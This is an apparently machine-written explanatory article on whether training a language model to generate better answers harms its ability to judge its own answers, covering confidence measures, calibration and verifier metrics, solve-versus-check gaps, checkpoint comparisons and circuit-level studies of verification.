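# Interference between generation and self-evaluation in shared-parameter models

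## How a language model judges its own answers and how that is scored

Interference between generation and self-evaluation occurs when training a language model to give better answers makes it a worse judge of those answers. This can happen because one network usually does both jobs. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can ask the model a question, then show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is right. A model that uses the same weights for both replies is called a shared-parameter model. Its assessment of its own answer, which can be a probability, a stated confidence or a verdict, is called self-evaluation. Much of the training behind today's strongest models targets only the answers.

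In self-critique, a model looks for faults in its own draft and rewrites it. In self-rewarding training, a model's verdicts on its own answers replace human labels, so errors in those verdicts carry over to the next version of the model. People who use a chatbot often have little besides its stated confidence to help them decide whether to check an answer. Interference would make all three less reliable just as the answers became more persuasive. But learning to generate better answers could also improve self-evaluation, since a model that has learned more mathematics can use it to check proofs.

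### How training shapes the answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The system draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text *x* of *T* tokens is therefore a product:

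$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the weights to make this product as large as possible on a very large body of existing text. The resulting base model does little except continue text. For example, it may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but it uses prompts paired with good responses so that the model learns to reply.

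In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output that gives each response a single number. The model being trained then writes new responses, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also applies a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the starting model's, which limits how far the model drifts.

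Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to sum all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs a set of tests. RLVR can train on the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Many recent recipes also drop the distance penalty, as Lambert notes, so nothing in the objective itself keeps the model near its starting point.

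A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm PPO trains an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward is still to come, and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

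$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantage, *A*, determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of each token in that answer, and how strongly. Suppose only one of the group's four answers is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 answers per question.

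In their usual form, supervised fine-tuning on answers, RLHF and RLVR are all generation training, because they reward a model's answers and not its judgements of those answers. In the prime-number example, the reward is 1 whether the model would afterwards rate 77 as certain or doubtful. Leading models go through many rounds of these stages, so comparing a base model with the finished model measures the combined effect of all the rounds.

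### Six forms of self-evaluation

Researchers use the term self-evaluation in a narrow and a wide sense. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses it only for prompts that ask a model to judge its own correctness, and lists token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among samples as separate categories. The wide sense covers all four and is more useful here, because generation training could damage any of them. To see how they differ, suppose a model answers "George Washington" when asked who was the first president of the United States.

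**Sequence probability** is the signal that takes the least computation. The model already assigns each token a probability as it writes the answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. If "George" had probability 0.8 and "Washington" 0.95, the product is 0.76. This number depends on phrasing. Had the model written "George Washington was the first president", with 0.9 for each of the four extra words, the product would be 0.50, although the answer is the same. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities largely removes the effect of length, and the two versions then score 0.87 and 0.89.

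Even the length-corrected score can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They used each scoring method to pick one of up to four sampled answers to each question, then measured how often a right pick scored higher than a wrong pick on another question. Guessing would give 50%. Raw sequence probability gave 39.8%, and the length-corrected version gave 50.1%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the score gave 73.8%.

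That last method is a variant of **P(True)**, introduced by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, added the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of option (A) as the next token. The model doesn't have to generate any text. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) uses a version that applies the logistic function to the difference between the logits of "True" and "False", pooled over spelling variants. With logits of 4 and 2, P(True) is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or 0.88.

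Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model typically has no explicit way to recognise that it wrote the proposed answer, which is just more text in the prompt. Their models' P(True) values clustered near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and became much better calibrated when it included some. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

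Whether P(True) improves on length-corrected probability depends on the model and the task. Phalod compared the two on multiple-choice questions, using the same ranking measure as Ren and colleagues. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ARC-Challenge, a science test, P(True) raised the score from 55.5% to 88.6%. For the small model TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, the same prompt lowered the score from 56.2% to 36.3%. Phalod also found that rewording the prompt could change the result for some small models, so a model's failure to self-evaluate under one prompt is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

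**Verbalised confidence** is a number that the model writes out. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model the question and its full response, asks "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?", requests a score from 0 to 100, and divides it by 100. The model might write 95 for the answer "Washington". In a variant, the model gives the number before it answers. *Position* (2026) treats this as the model's description of its own expected behaviour.

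Small models often judge their own answers badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal prompt, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities behind the written number may contain more information. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a score based on these probabilities. Each digit from 0 to 9 stands for a band of confidence, and the score is the average of the bands' midpoints, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the model gives 60% to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 7, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.87, whereas the written digit alone would put it in the top band.

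A **written verdict** is a model's statement that an answer is correct or incorrect. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave a model a problem and a proposed answer, had it reason step by step, and required it to finish with "correct" or "incorrect". When the answer is the model's own, this is called self-verification. A written verdict can draw on a long check of the work, which a single P(True) reading cannot, but a verdict of "correct" doesn't show whether the model was nearly sure or barely persuaded.

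**Agreement among samples** measures confidence without asking the model whether its answer is correct. The developer asks who the first president was ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If nine answers are Washington and one is Adams, the confidence in Washington is 0.9. The idea is that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it, but *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cautions that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A misconception learned in pretraining can produce ten identical wrong answers. Correct answers can also differ from one another. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models wrote many different correct programs for one coding task, so variety was no longer a sign of ignorance.

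The last form adds a **separate head**, a small output layer that takes the network's internal state as input and returns a number instead of a word. The layers beneath it, called the trunk, still serve both tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained such a head to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the results as labels, so a question with 20 right answers had a target of about 0.67. Training changed the entire network along with the head.

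Reward models have a similar structure. Lambert distinguishes a standard reward head from an outcome reward model and a value function. The reward head gives one quality score for a whole response, the outcome reward model estimates at every token whether the response will end in a right answer, and the value function predicts the reward still to come. Any of them becomes a form of self-evaluation when it is attached to the trunk that generated the response. PPO's value network is normally a separate copy of the model, so it does not share weights with the generator, and GRPO has no value network.

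Generation training acts directly on sequence probability because it works by making rewarded answers more probable, which also tends to make repeated samples more alike. It changes the other four signals (P(True), stated confidence, written verdicts and the output of a head) only through the weights they share with answering. A rise in sequence probability after RLVR therefore does not by itself show whether the model has become worse at judging an answer it is given.

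### Measuring calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and attaches a confidence of either 90% or 50% to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

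$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The model was right four times out of five at 90% confidence and twice out of five at 50%, so confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.1 in both bins. Each bin holds half of the answers, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, where zero is perfect calibration. The choice of bins affects the result. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while other researchers divided the confidence scale into equal intervals.

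Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that ECE can fall during reinforcement learning merely because accuracy rises. This matters for any before-and-after comparison. If a model reports 95% confidence in every answer and training lifts its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.15 even though its self-evaluation has not changed. Ma and colleagues also report a version of ECE that isolates overconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, but it would fall by the same amount in this example.

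The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins. In the table, each of the four right answers at 90% contributes 0.01, the wrong answer at 90% contributes 0.81, and each of the five answers at 50% contributes 0.25. The total is 2.10, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.21. Lower is better, and a model that always reports 50% confidence gets 0.25. The Brier score is a convenient summary because it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but a change in the score doesn't show which of the two changed.

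Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the absolute confidence values. It is usually measured by **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Ren and colleagues and Phalod used this measure.

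### Measuring verdicts

A verdict is either "accept" or "reject", so its measures are based on counts of accepted answers. Suppose the developer turns the confidences in the table into verdicts by accepting only the answers at 90%. Four of these answers are right and one is wrong.

- The **true positive rate** is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts: 4 out of 6, or 0.67.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of wrong answers that it accepts: 1 out of 4, or 0.25.
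- **Precision** is the share of accepted answers that are right: 4 out of 5, or 0.80.
- **Verifier gain** is precision minus the accuracy of all the answers: 0.80 − 0.60, or 0.20.

Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain, derived it from a procedure in which a model keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the verifier's precision, so the gain is the accuracy that checking adds. This is exact for repeated attempts at one question but approximate for a pool of questions, because questions whose answers the verifier readily accepts count for more in the pooled precision than in the procedure. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier made much the same comparison, between the accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5 and the accuracy of all answers.

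The share of verdicts that are right can hide a serious weakness called over-acceptance, a tendency to judge answers correct too often. The verifier above is right about seven of the ten answers because it accepts four right ones and rejects three wrong ones. A second verifier that accepts all six right answers and three of the four wrong ones is also right about seven, but its false positive rate is 0.75, its precision 0.67 and its gain only 0.07. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, yet 90% of its verdicts would be right on a model that answers correctly 90% of the time.

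Verifier gain has a weakness of its own, which appears when precision is written in terms of the accuracy *a* of the answers, the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a \cdot \text{TPR}}{a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

If generation training raises accuracy from 60% to 90% and the verifier still accepts 67% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, precision rises from 0.80 to 0.96. But the gain over accuracy shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch. The gain can therefore shrink after training even if the verifier is as good as before.

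### Why calibration and discrimination come apart

A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to check. Suppose a second model is also right 60% of the time, but states 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is about 0.39 because its average confidence is 98.6% and its accuracy is only 60%. The first model has the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.38 (lower is better), even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

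One of the two faults is easier to fix than the other. With a modest set of graded answers, a developer could learn to read the second model's 99% as "right" and its 98% as "wrong" without changing the weights. A common fix of this kind is temperature scaling, which softens extreme probabilities by dividing the logits by a constant. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single constant largely restored the calibration of an RLHF-trained model on several tests. Ren and colleagues observe that such rescaling cannot improve AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling also cannot help the model that always states 60%, because its stated confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong.

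## What counts as interference and what only resembles it

Interference occurs when training a model to generate answers makes it worse at evaluating its own answers, by changing weights that both tasks use. Suppose that after training on mathematics problems, a model accepts half of its own wrong answers, up from a third. The training may have damaged the model's judgement, which would be interference. But the model may also judge as well as before and accept more wrong answers only because they have become more convincing, which would not be interference.

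One test for interference compares the same model before and after generation training. The developer has both versions judge a fixed set of right and wrong answers to the same questions. If the later version is worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, the training has hurt its judging. If the earlier version writes the answers, only that version is judging its own work. Using answers from an outside author treats both versions alike, but then neither is evaluating itself in the strict sense. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) scores its judges this way, on solutions from another model. The questions should also be new to the model, because a model that memorised an answer during RLVR can judge other answers by comparing them with it.

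The other comparison is between shared and separate weights, with equal training. In the shared system, one network receives the generation training and any training in judging that the recipe includes. In the separate system, one copy of the network receives the generation training and a second copy receives the training in judging, in the same amounts. If the separate judge does better, sharing weights has hurt judging. If the shared one does better, learning to solve problems has also taught the network to check them. Two networks have twice as many weights as one, so a careful experimenter would also try two networks of half the size.

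Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) came close to this second comparison in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. They trained one network to solve problems and check its own solutions without an answer key, and also ran a variant with a frozen verifier. The shared verifier's verdicts improved during training, while the frozen verifier's got worse. But the frozen verifier wasn't trained to judge, so the result doesn't show how a separate verifier would have performed with the same training.

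### The claim in four premises

The thesis that generation training damages self-evaluation in a shared-parameter model needs four things to be true:

1. Both tasks use the same weights.
2. Generation training moves those weights in a direction that hurts judging.
3. The information needed for judging is lost, and not merely left unexpressed.
4. Separate weights would have avoided the loss.

The first premise, that generating and judging answers rely on the same weights, may not hold even though a shared-parameter model has only one set of weights. A network with billions of weights could do most of its generating in one part and most of its judging in another, and training the first part might then leave the second unchanged. Where the two do overlap, training on generation can either damage or improve judging.

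The third premise distinguishes losing the ability to judge answers from reporting those judgements badly. After training, a model may still represent the difference between right and wrong answers internally, even though its verdicts no longer reflect it. Researchers test for this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations. If a probe separates right answers from wrong ones as well after training as before, the training has changed only what the model reports, and a better prompt or a few graded examples may repair that. Similarly, a verifier that has begun accepting more answers, both right and wrong, may need only a new threshold. A fall in AUROC on the fixed answer set is therefore better evidence of lost information than a rise in the false positive rate.

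The fourth premise is the easiest to take for granted. A developer can always keep a copy of the old weights and use it as the judge. The copy retains its original ability to evaluate answers but lacks everything the generator has learned since. It may therefore judge older answers better than the current model does, but newer ones worse.

### The gap between solving and checking

Much of the evidence that seems to bear on these premises is actually about the difference between how well a model solves problems and how well it checks solutions. Researchers commonly expect checking to be easier. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason, that generation involves searching a vast space of possible answers and evaluation does not. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about logical deduction, where a solver has to find a chain of steps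 from the premises to the conclusion, while a checker only has to test whether a given chain is valid. If that is right, a model that checks no better than it solves looks defective, and generation training is an obvious possible cause.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the **generation-verification gap** as the accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier filters or reweights them, minus the accuracy of the unfiltered answers. When the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, this is the same as verifier gain. A relative version divides the gap by the room left for improvement, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 66.7% counts as 0.17.

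In base models, before any RLHF or RLVR, the gap between generation and checking was often missing. Qwen-2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters correctly answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of the factual questions in Natural Questions, and checking added less than one percentage point at every size. This is unsurprising if recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same fact as producing it. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% and checking added 17 points, but checking added next to nothing for the three smaller models, even though a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in.

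In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured solving and checking on the same scale. They sampled several answers to each question, scored one at random, and then scored the one the model chose as best. The difference between the two scores measures what the model's judgement adds. Across the language models of 2023 and 2024 and four tasks, choosing gave no statistically significant advantage in 54 of 56 tests. On the maths test GSM8K, it lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model from 42.5% to 36.6% but raised the score of the corresponding base model from 44.0% to 46.2%. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 models, choosing instead lowered the base model's score by 3.6 points and raised the instruction-tuned model's by 1.0, so the LLaMA-2 results alone are not enough to show interference.

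Jiang and colleagues suspected that the cause was pretraining on next-token prediction, which resembles answering more than judging. Two models trained on a different objective, filling in corrupted text, did gain from choosing on most tasks, by 4 to 6 points on two of them. The researchers caution that those models also differed in their training data and in other ways. Another of their experiments shows that the result depends heavily on the candidate answers. When they replaced the wrong candidates on a trivia test with right answers to unrelated questions, choosing beat random selection by a wide margin with the same models.

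The puzzle persists in stronger models. According to *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026), language models are often less accurate at checking than at solving the same tasks, and they accept right solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the final answer, for instance by shuffling the steps or deleting an essential one. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the share of spoiled solutions they marked as flawed ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. People who took a version of the test solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws.

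Sun and colleagues interpret this as a symptom of training that rewards right final answers, though they note that they did not test the effect of training. Their figures allow other interpretations. Finding a flaw in a solution whose answer is right is a different task from judging the answer, so a model could fail at it and still judge correctness well. One of the newer models also got the best score, which fits poorly with any simple view that more generation training means worse checking, although developers may have trained the newer models to evaluate reasoning as well. The team's probe results are relevant to whether information is lost. In the open model GPT-oss-20B, a probe separated valid from flawed reasoning about 89% of the time in cases that the model had judged correctly. On flawed solutions that had fooled the model, it did worse than chance, and a probe trained with those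 cases included stayed near chance. Linear probes therefore could not read the information in those cases, but without an earlier version of the model for comparison, it is unclear whether training removed the information or it was never present.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between checking an answer and producing one: computational, as in Sudoku; aesthetic, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it; and factual, the kind the study measured. The researchers invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrased statements of them. The training data contained no questions or verdicts. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and in most of them the resulting gap closed as generation caught up. Someone who tested such a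 model only when the gap was widest and again at the end would see the advantage of checking disappear, and could easily mistake this for damage to the model's ability to evaluate.

When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. The further training did make the models worse at judging a fixed set of facts, but it harmed their answers to the same questions more, so they were forgetting the facts. The interference thesis concerns a model whose answers improve while its judgement of them declines.

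The gap between solving and checking compares two abilities in one model at one time, whereas interference is a change in one ability between two training histories. The two can move independently. Suppose training raises a model's score from 50% to 85% on solving a set of problems and from 70% to 75% on judging a fixed set of answers. The model now checks less well than it solves, but its checking has improved. Suppose another model goes from 50% to 70% on solving and from 90% to 80% on judging. It still checks better than it solves, but training has made its checking worse. The two percentages also have different baselines, because guessing gives 50% on a balanced set of verdicts and close to 0% on open-ended mathematics.

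### Other causes of a poor score

A low score for self-evaluation, or a falling one, has at least four explanations besides interference.

A model may judge its answers poorly because it never learned to judge them. Song and colleagues found no positive gap under nearly any method of checking in their smallest models, such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2, even though these models could solve some of the problems. They suggest that most base models have seen worked checks of mathematics in pretraining but few checks of Sudoku, which would explain why smaller models can check mathematics but not Sudoku. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. The training had not taught the models that the old answer was now false, so they had no rejection to unlearn, even though the result looks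 like over-acceptance caused by training.

A better solver also makes fewer errors, and those that remain are harder to spot. The formula for precision implies that verifier gain shrinks as accuracy rises, even if the judge stays the same. The judge in the table below accepts 90% of right answers in every row. Only the solver's accuracy changes between the first two rows, yet the gain falls from 13.0 points to 4.2. Measuring the gain relative to the room for improvement doesn't fix this, because that figure rises even though the judge hasn't changed. In the last row, the wrong answers are also more convincing.

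| Answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain (points) | Gain relative to room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 73.0% | 13.0 | 32% |
| 90% | 50% | 94.2% | 4.2 | 42% |
| 90% | 80% | 91.0% | 1.0 | 10% |

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers and found that strong models' errors were more convincing. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared generators only on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' errors didn't simply come from harder questions. Weak models tend to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently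 from the mistake, which leaves less for a judge to catch. Li and colleagues' frozen verifier, whose verdicts got worse as the generator improved, fits the same pattern.

Filtering out the easy errors has a similar effect, because a model that has already removed every error it can recognise will find none in what remains. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the output of Qwen3 models and 73% of that of DeepSeek models, against 1% to 2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that the stronger families gain little from a separate check because they have already checked while solving. Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that had passed the models' own checks, and saw the gap shrink nearly to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model.

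A third possibility is that a model favours a familiar style. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resemble their own. This can distort even a comparison on a fixed answer set. If the earlier version of a model wrote the answers, only that version is judging its own style, so the later version may look stricter even if it has become worse at judging answers.

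Finally, the model may have forgotten how to give a verdict. A network trained for weeks to write solutions may respond to a request for "correct" or "incorrect" by solving the problem again and giving no verdict. Lu and colleagues discard outputs that lack a properly marked verdict. Zhou and colleagues give an unusable verdict half credit, and Jiang and colleagues give an unusable choice the score of the worst candidate. The scoring rule can determine whether accuracy appears to fall. Suppose a model gives 80 right verdicts out of 100 before training. Afterwards, 20 of its outputs contain no verdict, and 64 of the other 80 are right. Its accuracy is still 80% if the developer discards the failures, but 74% with half credit and 64% if failures count as errors. Formatting can also inflate measured gains. After one round of self-training, two of Song and colleagues' models gained more accuracy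 than the filtering could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the required form.

### A grid of checkpoints

A developer can separate several of these causes by varying the model that writes the answers and the model that judges them independently. Song and colleagues did this on GSM8K with Qwen-2 base models of four sizes. Each judge reasoned about an answer and scored it, and the table shows how many points of accuracy filtering by these scores added.

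| Model that wrote the answers | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The rows show that larger models are better judges. On the smallest model's answers, the largest judge added nine times as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. But judging adds less as the writer improves. In the last column, the largest judge's contribution fell from 21.6 points to 2.3 as the writer got better. These two trends roughly cancel along the diagonal, where each model judges its own answers, so the contribution there is nearly flat at two to three points from 1.5 billion parameters upwards. An ordinary study of self-verification reports only the diagonal, which makes larger models look no better at judging.

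These are different models, so comparing them can't show how training changes any one of them. To measure that, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at successive points in generation training) and has every checkpoint judge the answers of every other. Even two checkpoints are informative. In the invented figures below, the model's false positive rate on its own answers rises from 0.30 to 0.50 in all three cases, but the cause differs in each.

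| Writer and judge | Errors became harder | Judge became worse | Late model favours its own style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answers, early judge | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Early answers, late judge | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Late answers, early judge | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Late answers, late judge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the middle column shows the pattern expected from interference, in which the late judge does worse on both sets of answers. Real results will usually mix the three patterns. Each cell should use the same questions and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because differences in either could change the judge's measured accuracy. The developer should also report unusable verdicts separately and add AUROC to check that the late judge hasn't merely become more lenient.

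The late model's answers can also be used to test whether separate weights would help in practice. The early judge has had none of the later training, so it is at a disadvantage when judging these answers. If it still tells right answers from wrong ones better than the late model does, then keeping a copy of the old weights as a separate judge would have avoided at least part of the loss.

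## Where answering and checking happen inside the network

Researchers can test the first premise of the interference thesis, that answering and checking use the same weights, by finding which parts of the network each task depends on. A language model passes a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. A circuit is the small set of these components, and the connections between them, that produces the model's behaviour on one task.

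### A circuit for catching wrong sums

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) searched for both circuits in four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They wrote eight templates for short word problems with worked solutions. For example, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the solution says that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The prompt then asks for a verdict, and the model's next word is "valid" or "invalid". The researchers planted an error either in the sum (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples) or in the final answer (5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples).

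The standard way to find the parts of a network that cause a verdict is activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a solution with a planted error, which it calls invalid, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the matching solution without the error, which it calls valid.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. If the verdict moves towards "invalid", that component carries information about the error.

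Repeating this for every connection would be slow, since even the two smallest models have 84,715 connections at each token position. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the verdict is to each activation *z*:

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{error}} - z_{\text{no error}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}$$

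Here *P* is the difference between the logits for the two verdicts, and the slope comes from the run without the error. If an activation differs by 0.5 between the two prompts and *P* rises by 2 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 1. Bertolazzi and colleagues ranked the connections by the size of this estimate and kept the top 100. They then added 20 at a time until the circuit alone reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's logit difference. This took 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total.

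Most of these connections lie in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. Some attention heads there, which the researchers call consistency heads, attend strongly from the digits of the final answer to those of the sum's result when the two match. Such a head can detect without any arithmetic that 13 and 16 differ, so it should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples". All four models did miss most of these errors. In the table, a model gets credit only if it rejects the flawed solution and accepts the matching correct one.

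| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in sum and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models gave the right result 100% of the time when the prompt stopped at the equals sign. But the circuits that compute the sum lie mostly in higher layers than the checking circuits. Linear probes on the general-purpose Qwen could recover the correct result only from those higher layers, so the middle layers compare the two numbers before the network has finished computing the sum.

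Two interventions support this account. In the first, the researchers took the attention patterns of a few consistency heads from prompts where the numbers disagreed, amplified them about threefold, and inserted them into prompts where the numbers agreed but were wrong. All four models became much better at detecting the errors. In the second, the researchers added the general-purpose Qwen's activations from layer 22, where the correct result is available, to layer 1. Its accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points, with little loss on the errors in the sum alone. The same change helped Llama much less.

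The evidence comes from small models giving one-word verdicts on single-digit additions, in solutions that the researchers wrote rather than the models. Edge attribution patching can also miss parts of a circuit. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) examines a model that checks its own work. It was trained by reinforcement learning on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number when the model reached it, and all but one of these were at or below layer 22, roughly the first half of the network. Disabling heads of this type could stop the model from verifying its answers. This model also checks by comparing numbers, although a correct check in CountDown mostly requires comparing the result with the target.

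### What the maths-tuned model implies

The two Qwen models in the table have the same size and architecture, but one had much more training in mathematics. That model scored 99% when checking for errors in the sum, against 60.5% for the general-purpose model, which suggests that learning to solve problems doesn't generally damage checking. Better arithmetic can't explain the difference, because both models computed these sums perfectly.

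The maths-tuned model scored lower on the repeated errors, at 3.4% against 12.4%, but this is weak evidence of damage because both scores are close to zero. A noisy judge will reject some flawed solutions by luck, while a judge that reliably compares numbers will approve every solution whose numbers agree. The maths-tuned model's checking circuits for the two kinds of planted error are also smaller, with 66 connections between them against 249. Its training may therefore have sharpened the comparison without adding a check of the sum. The probe results weaken the case that the order of the layers alone explains the missed errors. Probes recovered the correct result with moderate accuracy from the middle layers of both Phi-3 and the maths-tuned Qwen, yet Phi-3 was the best model at catching repeated errors and the maths-tuned Qwen was the worst.

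The two models differ in their data as well as in how their developers rewarded them, and mathematical text contains worked checks, so comparing them is not a before-and-after test of generation training. But the comparison rules out one simple version of the thesis, that more skill at solving always comes with worse verdicts. The models also rank in opposite orders on the two columns, which shows why an experimenter should report kinds of error separately.

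### Whether good answers go with good judgements

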